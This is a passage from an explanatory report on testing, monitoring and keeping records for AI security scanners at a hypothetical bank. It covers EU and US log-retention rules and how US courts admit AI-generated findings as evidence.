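Together, the scanner and the testers have found 70 different flaws, so about 30 would remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and count how many in a second catch are marked.

The estimate assumes that a flaw the testers found is no more likely than any other to be on the scanner's list. In practice, both probably find the easy flaws first. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low, so the bank should read the result as "at least 30 remain". This minimum is still useful for an annual certification because it comes from real flaws in the bank's own systems.

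The bank can also check its earlier decisions against actual attacks. After attackers exploited finding C, the bank should reopen it and look for other closed findings with the same features, such as a low rating on a server that exchanges data with payments. The method that led the bank to close finding C may have a fault that affected those decisions too.

### Testing again after a model update

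The bank should repeat the 120-flaw test whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change, and compare the results flaw by flaw.

Suppose the old version found 96 flaws and the new one finds 99. The new version may find 15 flaws that the old one missed but miss 12 that the old one found. If most of those 12 are missing password checks, the update has made the scanner worse at finding flaws like A, even though its overall rate has risen slightly.

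Some of the difference between the old and updated versions' results is chance, and the bank can measure how much by running the old version twice. If those two runs disagree about 25 flaws, a disagreement about 27 after the update is little evidence of a real change. A lopsided disagreement is stronger evidence. If the updated version finds four flaws that the old one missed, but misses 16 that the old one found, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

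To catch unannounced changes, the bank needs to run a smaller test at regular intervals. Suppose the scanner normally finds 90 per cent of the flaws in a set. Every week, the bank runs it on 20 of those flaws and investigates if it finds 14 or fewer.

| True detection rate | Chance that a weekly test triggers an investigation |
|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 1% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 60% | 87% |

With this rule, the bank would get a false alarm about once every 20 months and would probably notice a collapse within a week. A modest decline to 80 per cent would take about five weeks to notice on average, and meanwhile the bank might close findings or sign statements based on the weaker scanner's results. A larger weekly test would shorten the delay but cost more. The bank should also replace some of the 20 flaws from time to time, in case its engineers tune the scanner to pass the test.

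A provider may retire a model before the bank has finished testing the next one. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* explains that, under the April guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first use but can make exceptions for urgent business needs, with other controls to compensate. The guidance doesn't cover language models, but this approach suits them well. The invented bank could start using the new model at once and, until testing is complete, require a second analyst to review every closure without seeing the model's rating.

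### When a vendor won't disclose its design

Many banks buy a finished scanning product and never learn how it works. Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed description could help attackers avoid detection and help competitors. The April guidance imposes no requirements, so FindKnowDo overstates it by writing that it "required" banks to validate vendors' models, monitor them and document any customisation. The guidance also doesn't cover generative AI.

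Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms, argues that models a bank rents fall instead under the agencies' June 2023 guidance on third-party risk. That guidance isn't binding either. But a bank that hires a vendor remains responsible for its own security, and it must answer an examiner's questions whether or not the vendor helps.

Fortunately, the bank can measure how many planted flaws a product finds without knowing anything about its design. It needs certain facts and rights from the vendor, and should get them into the contract before it pays:

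- **Permission to test:** the right to run the product on planted flaws and to show the results to auditors and examiners. Some software contracts restrict this.
- **Notice of changes:** the name and version of the underlying model for each scan, with a warning before the vendor changes it.
- **Complete results:** the raw output, and a status for every component that shows whether the product examined it, skipped it or refused.
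- **Filtering rules:** which findings the product hides or merges before the bank sees them.
- **The vendor's own tests:** detection and false-alarm rates by language and type of flaw, with enough detail to judge the method.
- **An exit:** a way to export past findings, and time to move to another product.

A vendor's published detection rate can't replace the bank's own trial, even if the vendor reported it honestly, because the vendor measured it on other code. If the vendor's tests contained no COBOL, a rate of 95 per cent wouldn't measure how well the tool finds COBOL flaws, which make up half of the invented bank's flaws.

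Testing from the outside also has limits, because it covers only the flaws that the validator thought of. Knowledge of the design might reveal a weakness in the product that nobody thought to test. For example, the product might read only the first part of very long files. The validator can test for this by planting the same flaw near the start and near the end of a long file, but would have to suspect the problem first.

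If a vendor refuses to allow testing or to say which components the product skipped, the bank can still use the product to find possible flaws, because the bank's engineers can confirm each one with their own test. It should not use the product to close findings or support a certification, since both depend on whether the product missed any flaws.

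## Which laws and standards require logs, and for how long

A bank that has tested its scanner still has to decide how long to keep the output, and supervisors' non-binding guidance on models doesn't settle the question. The EU's AI Act, the best-known law on AI logs, probably doesn't cover vulnerability scanners. Several cybersecurity rules apply whatever tool found the flaw, and some require records to be kept for years.

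### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act places its logging duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, which reproduces the Act's text, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
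- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

A provider develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one. A bank that builds a scanner around a rented model could be both.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant. Nobody could replay finding C from only the start, end and error messages of each scan, but a provider could argue that logging these is enough.

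Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data protection law may limit how long a bank can keep alert logs, because they contain personal information about employees. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial law already requires.

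Keeping logs for six months would have been too short for finding C, because the bank could have deleted them in early September, two months before the attack. The bank would struggle to defend six months as suitable for a tool whose mistakes may take longer to surface, but the Act gives no method for choosing a better period.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that when people and AI make high-risk decisions together, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough, because they can miss failures in how people delegate work or exercise oversight. This is an ambitious reading of the law, since Article 12 mentions the people who verify results only in its list for biometric systems. It is still good design advice, as the analyst's missing reasons for closing finding C show.

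None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the three articles without changing them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

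Systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change, so a bank that switches models every few months may lose the exemption for its system.

### Whether a vulnerability scanner is high-risk

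An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because Annex III lists its use. The invented bank's scanner isn't part of a regulated product. Annex III includes safety components used to run critical infrastructure, but this covers only digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, not banking.

Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, strengthens the case for exclusion. It states that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

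The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies this distinction to several security tools. It places a decoy system that neutralises attacks outside the infrastructure category, along with tools that help detect unauthorised access or identify stolen data. The examples don't include a vulnerability scanner, but a tool that only reports flaws has even less direct effect on physical safety than one that neutralises attacks. The draft would also limit the category to organisations that an EU country has formally identified as critical.

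The argument is weaker for an agent that acts on its findings. Suppose a water company connects its scanner to an agent that installs patches on pump controllers, and a bad patch could cut off the supply or damage the pipes. Under a provision the Omnibus added, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A recital can help interpret that provision but can't override it.

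Under the draft guidelines, connected systems are assessed together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so the company couldn't easily avoid the problem by classifying the scanner and the patching agent separately. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't be enough either, because classification depends on a system's intended purpose. The draft doesn't address the new provision because the Commission published it about two months before the Omnibus became law.

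A security tool that monitors employees could fall under a different part of Annex III, which covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Using a model to check whether a single 3 a.m. login came from an intruder is probably outside that category, but using one to continuously score each employee's risk of stealing data is much closer to it, even if the security department runs the model.

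Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that an earlier Commission document treated AI cybersecurity components in radio equipment as high-risk. The Omnibus weakens that reading, because a product that needs outside assessment solely for reasons other than health and safety no longer meets one of the conditions for high-risk status. A manufacturer of wireless routers may still need legal advice on this point.

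The bank's scanner is therefore almost certainly not high-risk, even if an EU subsidiary uses it. The bank would be wrong to justify deleting a scan record by citing the AI Act's six-month minimum.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's reports and vulnerability records

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds that organisations supporting open-source projects must also report to the extent they are involved in developing the products. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* overstates the duty by applying it to "all entities".

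The invented bank uses its payments service and file-transfer software only internally, so neither would normally be covered. A mobile app that it offers to customers in the EU could be covered.

A correct AI finding does not by itself trigger a report. Under the Act, as quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if "reliable evidence" shows that an attacker has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Finding A would not have met this definition when the bank's engineers confirmed it, because their test was authorised.

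A model's verdict on an alert is harder to classify. Suppose a manufacturer's model reports at 10:00 on Monday that someone is exploiting a flaw in the company's product, and an analyst confirms this from network records at 15:00. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer has 24 hours from the moment it becomes aware to send an early warning, and 72 hours from that moment to send a full notification.

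If awareness began with the analyst's confirmation, the early warning is due by 15:00 on Tuesday and the full notification by 15:00 on Thursday. A regulator might argue that awareness began at 10:00, especially if the model's verdicts are usually right. The manufacturer should record both times and the evidence it had at each. The safe choice is to meet the deadlines counted from 10:00. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, the manufacturer has a month to submit the final report.

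Manufacturers send these reports to ENISA and a national response team. Brombach's summary calls the reports public, but the provision it quotes requires only that manufacturers notify those two bodies. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says a separate EU regulation sets out when the two bodies may delay passing the information on. Delay matters because a report may describe a flaw that other customers haven't patched.

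From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to document the vulnerabilities they become aware of, along with relevant information from outsiders. A company that receives AI-written reports can discard obvious nonsense, but it will need some basis for judging a report irrelevant. The EU's new product liability rules give it another reason to record that basis.

The Act requires manufacturers to keep a product's technical documentation for at least ten years after sale, or for the support period if that is longer. That documentation describes how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities, but it isn't clear that each vulnerability record must be kept that long. The Act doesn't specifically require anyone to keep the prompt or output that led to a finding.

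### Financial firms in the EU and New York

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other EU financial firms since January 2025. Its technical rules require these firms to scan systems that support critical or important functions at least once a week. Firms must also record the vulnerabilities they detect and monitor them until they are resolved.

The rules don't specify when an AI finding becomes a detected vulnerability, so it is safer to record every finding when the model reports it and add the outcome later. If a firm recorded only confirmed flaws, it would have no entry for a real flaw that an analyst wrongly dismissed, such as finding C.

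Under DORA, each firm chooses how long to keep its logs, taking into account its business and security objectives, the reason for recording the event, and its risk assessment. It must also protect the logs from tampering and deletion, and synchronise its systems' clocks to a reliable time source. A firm would find it difficult to justify keeping scan records for only thirty days if they support an annual decision.

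New York's rule is more definite. Section 500.06 of the state's cybersecurity regulation requires two sets of records, to the extent that a firm's risk assessment makes them applicable:

- Records that allow the firm to reconstruct material financial transactions, kept for at least five years.
- Audit trails designed to detect and respond to cybersecurity events that could materially harm the firm's normal operations, kept for at least three years.

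The second duty plausibly covers a model that sorts alerts, because its verdicts determine which events the bank responds to. If the bank closed the alert about the 3 a.m. login in March 2026, it should keep the verdict and the underlying data until at least March 2029. The case is weaker for a model that reads source code, because it looks for flaws rather than attacks.

The bank should still keep the code scans, because the five-year rule for certification records covers them. For finding C, that means keeping the file until at least April 2032. The five-year rule is a general cybersecurity rule with no mention of AI logs, but it requires the bank to keep records roughly ten times as long as the AI Act's minimum.

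### CIP-007 and the decision not to patch

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which are mandatory for many owners and operators of the electricity grid. One of these standards, CIP-007-6, specifies what evidence a company must leave if it doesn't install a patch. Its patching rules apply to computer systems whose failure could have a medium or high impact on the grid.

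A company must first name the sources it watches for security patches, such as its suppliers' websites. It then repeats a cycle. Suppose a power company completes an evaluation on 1 March, and a supplier releases a patch on 2 March.

| Step | Latest date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate whether new patches apply to the company's systems | 5 April, 35 days after the last evaluation | A dated evaluation of the patches released since 1 March |
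| Install the patch, write a mitigation plan, or revise an existing plan | 10 May, 35 days after completing the evaluation | An installation record or a dated plan |
| Carry out the plan | The date set in the plan | Records of the work, and approval for any extension |

The company can delay installing an applicable patch, but it must have a mitigation plan that states what it will do about the vulnerability and by when. For example, the company might block remote access to the affected controllers by 15 May and install the patch during a shutdown on 20 September. If the shutdown slips to November, a designated senior manager or that manager's delegate must approve the extension.

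If the bank had applied the same rule to finding C from the day the analyst closed it, someone would have had to fix the flaw or write a plan by 7 April. "Agree with model" would not have been enough, because it doesn't include an action or a date.

The rule still has gaps that a bank should not copy. The plan doesn't have to explain why the company delayed the patch, so an auditor may see a sensible schedule without learning whether the delay was necessary. A patch that the company judges inapplicable needs no plan, so if an AI agent wrongly reports that one of 400 patches doesn't apply, the process for that patch ends there. The company should keep the agent's reasons for every "not applicable" verdict and have someone test a sample against the installed software.

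The cycle also starts only when a supplier releases a patch. An AI model may find a flaw months earlier, and a flaw in software the company wrote may never get a supplier's patch. A companion standard, CIP-010, partly fills this gap by requiring a vulnerability assessment at least every 15 months. The company must document the results and keep an action plan with a completion date and current status.

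CIP-007 requires companies to keep evidence of compliance for three calendar years, but most security event logs for only 90 days. Suppose a power company evaluates a patch and postpones it, and attackers exploit the flaw eight months later. An auditor could still read the mitigation plan, but the logs that might show whether anyone had used the flaw in the first few months could be gone. A company that postpones a patch should therefore keep the affected system's logs at least until it has installed the patch and checked for earlier intrusions.

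### Technical standards for AI logs

ISO/IEC 24970 is the main international attempt to standardise AI logs. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model (an agreed structure for the information in a log). Organisations are supposed to use it with a risk management system, so each still has to decide which events matter for its own risks. The published scope doesn't set a retention period or deal specifically with security findings.

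The international text of ISO/IEC 24970 is finished or nearly finished. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, records in *ISO/IEC DIS 24970* that voting on an earlier draft closed on 11 February 2026, and StandICT.eu lists a final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body, already cites "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but lists the European version as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the planned European publication date and links the project to the AI Act.

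If Europe keeps to that schedule, companies will have less than six months between publication and the first high-risk deadline. The Commission must also list the standard in the EU's Official Journal before companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the AI Act. The same European committee has been drafting a second document, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

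A bank can use the ISO/IEC text to design its log now, as long as it records which version it followed. The bank will still need to add security details, such as the exact software build and the test that confirmed or disproved a finding.

### Retention periods compared

If several rules cover the same file, the bank should normally keep it for the longest period. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

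| Rule | Who is bound | What they keep | For how long | In force? | Does it reach the model's inputs and outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Automatic event logs | At least 6 months | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only where relevant to the Act's purposes, and probably not for a scanner |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers and, in part, open-source stewards | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | No set log period | Yes, since 11 September 2026 | No |
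| Cyber Resilience Act, product records | Manufacturers | Known vulnerabilities and technical documentation | At least 10 years for the documentation; unclear for each vulnerability record | No; from 11 December 2027 | Not specifically |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Detected vulnerabilities and security logs | A period the firm must justify | Yes | Not specifically |
| New York, section 500.06 | Firms licensed by the state's financial regulator | Transaction records and security audit trails | 5 years and 3 years | Yes | Plausibly, for alert verdicts |
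| New York, section 500.17(b) | The same firms | Records supporting the annual filing | 5 years | Yes | Yes, if the filing relies on them |
| CIP-007-6 | Owners and operators of covered grid systems | Patch evaluations and mitigation plans; event logs | 3 calendar years; 90 days | Yes | Only if the company uses them as its evidence |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | AI event logs | None in the published scope | Voluntary; European version unfinished | Depends on the events the user chooses |

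## Getting AI findings and logs admitted as evidence

A jury may never see the file on finding C, even if the file is kept for five years. Admissibility, meaning whether a court will consider an item as evidence, depends on rules that auditors and examiners don't have to follow. US federal courts use the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have similar rules. How much a party must prove under these rules depends on why it is offering the finding.

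### What the finding is meant to prove

Suppose customers whose data the attackers took in November sue the invented bank in federal court. Both sides want to use finding C.

| Who offers it | What they want to prove | Does the finding have to be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The bank knew about the flaw from 3 March | No |
| Bank | The analyst closed the finding after reading a low rating | No |
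| Customers | The server really had the flaw on 3 March | Yes |
| Bank | The flaw posed little risk at the time | Yes |

To prove what the bank knew or why it acted, a party only has to show that the model returned the finding and that the analyst read it. A mistaken warning can still alert the bank, and an incorrect low rating can still explain the analyst's decision.

Using the finding to prove the server's condition is much harder, because the jury would then be relying on the model for a fact. The party offering the finding must show that the model's method is reliable. The bank would struggle to show this for the low rating, since its prompt left out the machines connected to the server. If the bank has a backup of the server from March, the customers may not need the model at all, because their expert can trigger the flaw on the backup.

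Jurors may struggle to consider a rating as an explanation for a decision without also treating it as true. Under Rule 105, either side can ask the judge to instruct jurors to use the rating only to explain the decision. Under Rule 403, the judge can exclude the rating altogether if the danger of confusion or unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

### Showing that the record is genuine

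The party must authenticate the record whatever its purpose in offering it. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims it is. The simplest method is testimony from a witness with knowledge, under Rule 901(b)(1). For example, the engineer who runs the scanner could identify the file on finding C and explain how the bank saved it.

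Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can instead describe a process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result". For finding C, the relevant process depends on what the party wants to prove. If the bank wants to prove what the analyst read, the process is the logging software, and the engineer can explain that it saves each response as it arrives. If the customers want to prove that the flaw existed, the process is the scanner, and they would need evidence of how often its findings are right.

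Courts sometimes require very little proof under this rule. An April 2026 memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, discusses *United States v. Gafford*, a 2025 appeal over stolen mail. A witness had mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own home and followed its signal to the defendant's address. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had first tried it on an item mailed to her brother, which arrived. The court found this sufficient. Daniel Capra, the law professor who wrote the memo as the committee's reporter, objects that it was sufficient only because the standard for authentication is low.

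A clean result would be almost no reason to trust scan B, because a scanner that missed every flaw would have reported the same thing. One successful trial is some reason to trust a tracking device, since its owner can see whether it reports the right location.

### Certificates in place of witnesses

Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to authenticate electronic evidence with a written certificate instead of testifying in person. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The other side must receive notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

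For finding C, the engineer could certify under Rule 902(13) how the logging software captured the model's response and the agent's 41 commands. A forensic examiner could certify under Rule 902(14) that the copy for the court has the same hash as the original. The bank also needs the outside timestamp, because matching hashes wouldn't show that the original was unchanged since March.

A vague certificate may not be enough to get records admitted. In *United States v. Gogic*, a 2025 drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors wanted to use spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from an encrypted network. Their certificate said in general terms that the files came from a storage medium holding data the police had collected. The defendant's experts argued that AI tools had probably helped create the spreadsheets and that someone had modified the data several times.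 The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without more evidence of accuracy, because the certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable.

A bank could make the same mistake by certifying a copy of its findings database. If other software had shortened the model's responses before storing them, the certificate would authenticate only the shortened versions. So the certificate should describe every step between the model's response and the stored entry.

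Even a thorough certificate establishes only that the record is authentic. Under the official note to Rule 902(13), the other side can still argue that the information in the record is unreliable.

### Hearsay and business records

Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine that person. The analyst's note isn't hearsay when the bank offers it only to show why the bank closed finding C.

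A model isn't a person, so its output normally falls outside the hearsay rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) adds a practical reason in its May report: cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But this removes only the hearsay objection and doesn't make the output trustworthy.

The file on finding C also contains statements by people. The analyst wrote "Agree with model", and an employee may have written last year's rating of "low", which the bank included in the prompt. If the bank offers either as proof that the flaw was minor, it needs an exception to the hearsay rule. The usual one is Rule 803(6), for business records, which has these conditions:

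- Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time.
- The business kept the record as part of its regular activity and routinely made records of that kind.
- A qualified witness or a certificate establishes these facts.
- The other side doesn't show that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

The closure note of 3 March probably qualifies, because the bank's analysts write one whenever they close a finding. An explanation the analyst writes in November probably doesn't, because it comes eight months late and the analyst by then has a decision to defend. Courts have been wary of such records since 1943, when the Supreme Court in *Palmer v. Hoffman* upheld the exclusion of a train driver's statement to the railway about a fatal accident.

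The customers have an easier task. Under Rule 801(d)(2), an employee's statement about their own work isn't hearsay when the other side offers it against the employer. The same rule covers a statement that a party has adopted as its own. The customers could argue that by writing "Agree with model", the analyst adopted the model's whole finding for the bank, including that the flaw existed.

### Expert testimony and the Daubert factors

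When a witness gives an opinion based on specialised knowledge, Rule 702 requires the party calling the witness to show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to check reliability before the jury hears the expert, and suggested five factors to consider.

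Suppose the bank calls a security engineer to testify, based on scan B, that its public website had no serious flaws on 9 December 2025.

| Daubert factor | The bank's evidence for scan B |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes; the scanner found 18 of 20 planted flaws |
| Has it had peer review and publication? | Researchers have published studies of similar scanners, but not of this bank's setup |
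| What is its error rate? | It missed 10 per cent in the trial, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent |
| Do standards control its use? | The record names the model version, the prompt and the settings |
| Do experts in the field generally accept it? | For finding flaws, largely; for proving that there are none, much less |

This evidence could support testimony that the scan would have found most flaws of the kinds included in the trial, but not testimony that there were no serious flaws. A judge could allow the first opinion and exclude the second.

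For finding A, the engineer can avoid most of these difficulties by testifying about the working test. The AI model showed where to look, but the engineer's opinion is based on what happened when they sent a request without a password. An expert who triggers finding C on a backup from March could likewise testify about that test.

Scholars disagree about whether good test results can make up for a model that nobody can fully explain. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that *Daubert* requires a judge to assess the method as well as the result, and that a neural network's hidden layers prevent the judge from assessing the method. Their example is an image system that seemed to recognise horses but had learned to look for a copyright tag found only on the horse photographs. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney reply that independent tests can establish reliability without a full explanation, although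 they found little such testing of the programs that courts encounter.

The argument from testing is stronger for a scanner, because testing with planted flaws directly measures what the bank needs to know. But the horse example is a reason for caution, because the other side could ask whether the model found the flaws themselves or only comments the engineers had left beside them.

### What courts have decided about experts who used AI

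So far, courts have mostly ruled on experts who used AI in their own work. Capra's memo collects several of these rulings. Their outcomes depend heavily on how much of the analysis the expert could defend without the AI tool.

In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer testified that a maul for splitting wood had a defective design. After finishing the report, the engineer asked ChatGPT to confirm the conclusions. The court admitted the testimony because the engineer had relied on decades of experience and independent analysis. The court saw "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired the engineer's method.

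The expert in *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025) relied on software for the analysis itself when calculating damages for eight patents. The expert used one tool's score for each patent's importance but couldn't explain how the tool calculated it. The expert understood a second tool, which its maker describes as AI-powered, but had no reason for giving all of its factors equal weight. The court excluded the testimony based on both tools. The ruling on the second tool matters for severity ratings because an expert could understand exactly how the bank's scanner works and still be unable to justify using its "low" rating as a measure of risk to the bank.

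In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal court excluded an expert's declaration because the expert had used AI to help draft it and hadn't noticed that some of the citations were invented.

The earlier *Matter of Weber* (2024), from a New York state court, is the closest to a bank's problem with an old scan. An expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a damages calculation but couldn't remember the prompt or say which sources Copilot had used. The judge entered the same prompt into Copilot several times and got a different figure each time. The court found no evidence that the tool was reliable, in general or in that case. The invented bank kept the full prompt for finding C, so its expert could produce it in court. Because the same prompt may produce different ratings, the expert should run it many times and report how often the rating changes before the other side does.

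After a judge admits an expert's evidence, the expert still has to persuade the jury. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported on a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create a report.

### The gap that proposed Rule 707 would close

The bank could also try to avoid Rule 702 by not calling an expert. An analyst who knows how to start the scanner, but not how well it works, could testify to having run scan B and submit its output, "no vulnerabilities found". A certificate under Rule 902(13) might replace the analyst's testimony. Rule 702 governs expert testimony, so it doesn't clearly apply to either arrangement, and the jury could receive what amounts to an expert opinion with no check on its reliability.

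The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft it published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it as testimony. A court could admit this evidence only if it met Rule 702's reliability requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

Supporters of the proposed federal evidence rule for AI argue that courts can already admit unreliable AI output without it. Some critics, including the Washington Legal Foundation in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer such output. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.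 Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May that defenders already see such evidence. Owens distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool's conclusions about patterns in those contents.

The same distinction applies to security records. The bank's log of the commands an agent ran is closer to the phone copy, while a rating of "low" is a conclusion.

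The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing proposed Rule 707 in May 2025. A year later, it told the committee that it would prefer to have no such rule, arguing that the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert was still hypothetical and that judges could already require an expert. The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

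According to the law firm Proskauer, the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, worried that the rule was broad enough to make parties prove the reliability of location data and surveillance footage, which courts now admit routinely. Others pointed to the cost of technical experts, which would most burden people suing large companies. In the invented case, the customers might have to pay an expert to show that the bank's own scanner is reliable before they could use its finding.

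Some objectors accepted the aim but disliked borrowing Rule 702. According to testimony for a January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit machines. Capra answers that a separate standard would be worse, because the same output would then face one test when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did. The rulings on experts support Capra, since those judges had no apparent difficulty applying Rule 702 to AI tools.

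### How the proposal stalled in 2026

The committee had received 59 comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. On 7 May the committee discussed a rewritten version that covers only "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

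The draft's explanatory note lists matters for a judge to consider, most of which would be familiar to a bank that had validated its scanner. They include whether anyone has tested the system in conditions like those in the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, what records it keeps and deletes, and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". A bank that rents its model usually can't reproduce an output exactly, but a complete record would still allow an audit.

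The advisory committee decided not to publish the new version for comment until technical experts and trial lawyers had discussed it. In early June its parent body, the Standing Committee, also left the rule for further study. The advisory committee scheduled its discussion for 15 October in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked it to consider whether the opposing party can properly test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*).

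That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. If they revive it, the rule can't take effect before December 2029, because it needs another round of comments and Supreme Court approval. Any trial over finding C might well be finished by then. The bank should prepare to meet Rule 702 anyway, since a judge who doubts a scanner can already ask for an expert.

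The committee is also holding back a draft Rule 901(c), on evidence fabricated with generative AI. Suppose the customers claim that the bank used a chatbot to write a careful reason for closing finding C and dated it 3 March. Under the draft, they would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the entry was fake. The bank would then have to prove that the entry was more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than authentication now requires. The committee isn't convinced that courts need this rule yet, because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

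### Whether to repeal Rule 901(b)(9)

Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, argues for repealing Rule 901(b)(9). The other examples in Rule 901(b) are ways to identify a particular document, recording or other item, but this one concerns whether a process gives accurate results. Imwinkelried thinks judges shouldn't decide that question of reliability under the low standard for authentication. Capra agrees that the wording is misplaced but warns that repeal could make it harder to use readings from simple devices, such as electronic scales and blood pressure machines.

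*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, tested that concern by searching for federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss authentication under the rule. It found 19. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them, and 13 of the 19 also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge. Almost all the cases involved computers, phones or similar electronics, and none involved the simple devices that worry Capra. The essay concludes that repeal might cause little disruption.

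The study is weaker evidence about simple devices than about computers. Lawyers rarely dispute a reading from a scale, and judges rarely write opinions about undisputed evidence, so the rule could be useful in many cases that the search would miss.

The opinions support Imwinkelried's complaint that courts confuse authenticity with reliability. For example, a Mississippi court held that certificates couldn't authenticate a UPS truck's movement data because they didn't address the accuracy of the system that recorded it. Authentication normally requires showing only that the data came from the truck, and the certificates might have been enough for that.

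Repeal would change little for the invented bank, because its engineer, as a witness with knowledge, could still give the same testimony about the logging software. The phrase "produces an accurate result" also appears in Rule 902(13), so the confusion would remain there unless the committee amended that rule too.

### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. The party relying on the computer then has to prove that it was.

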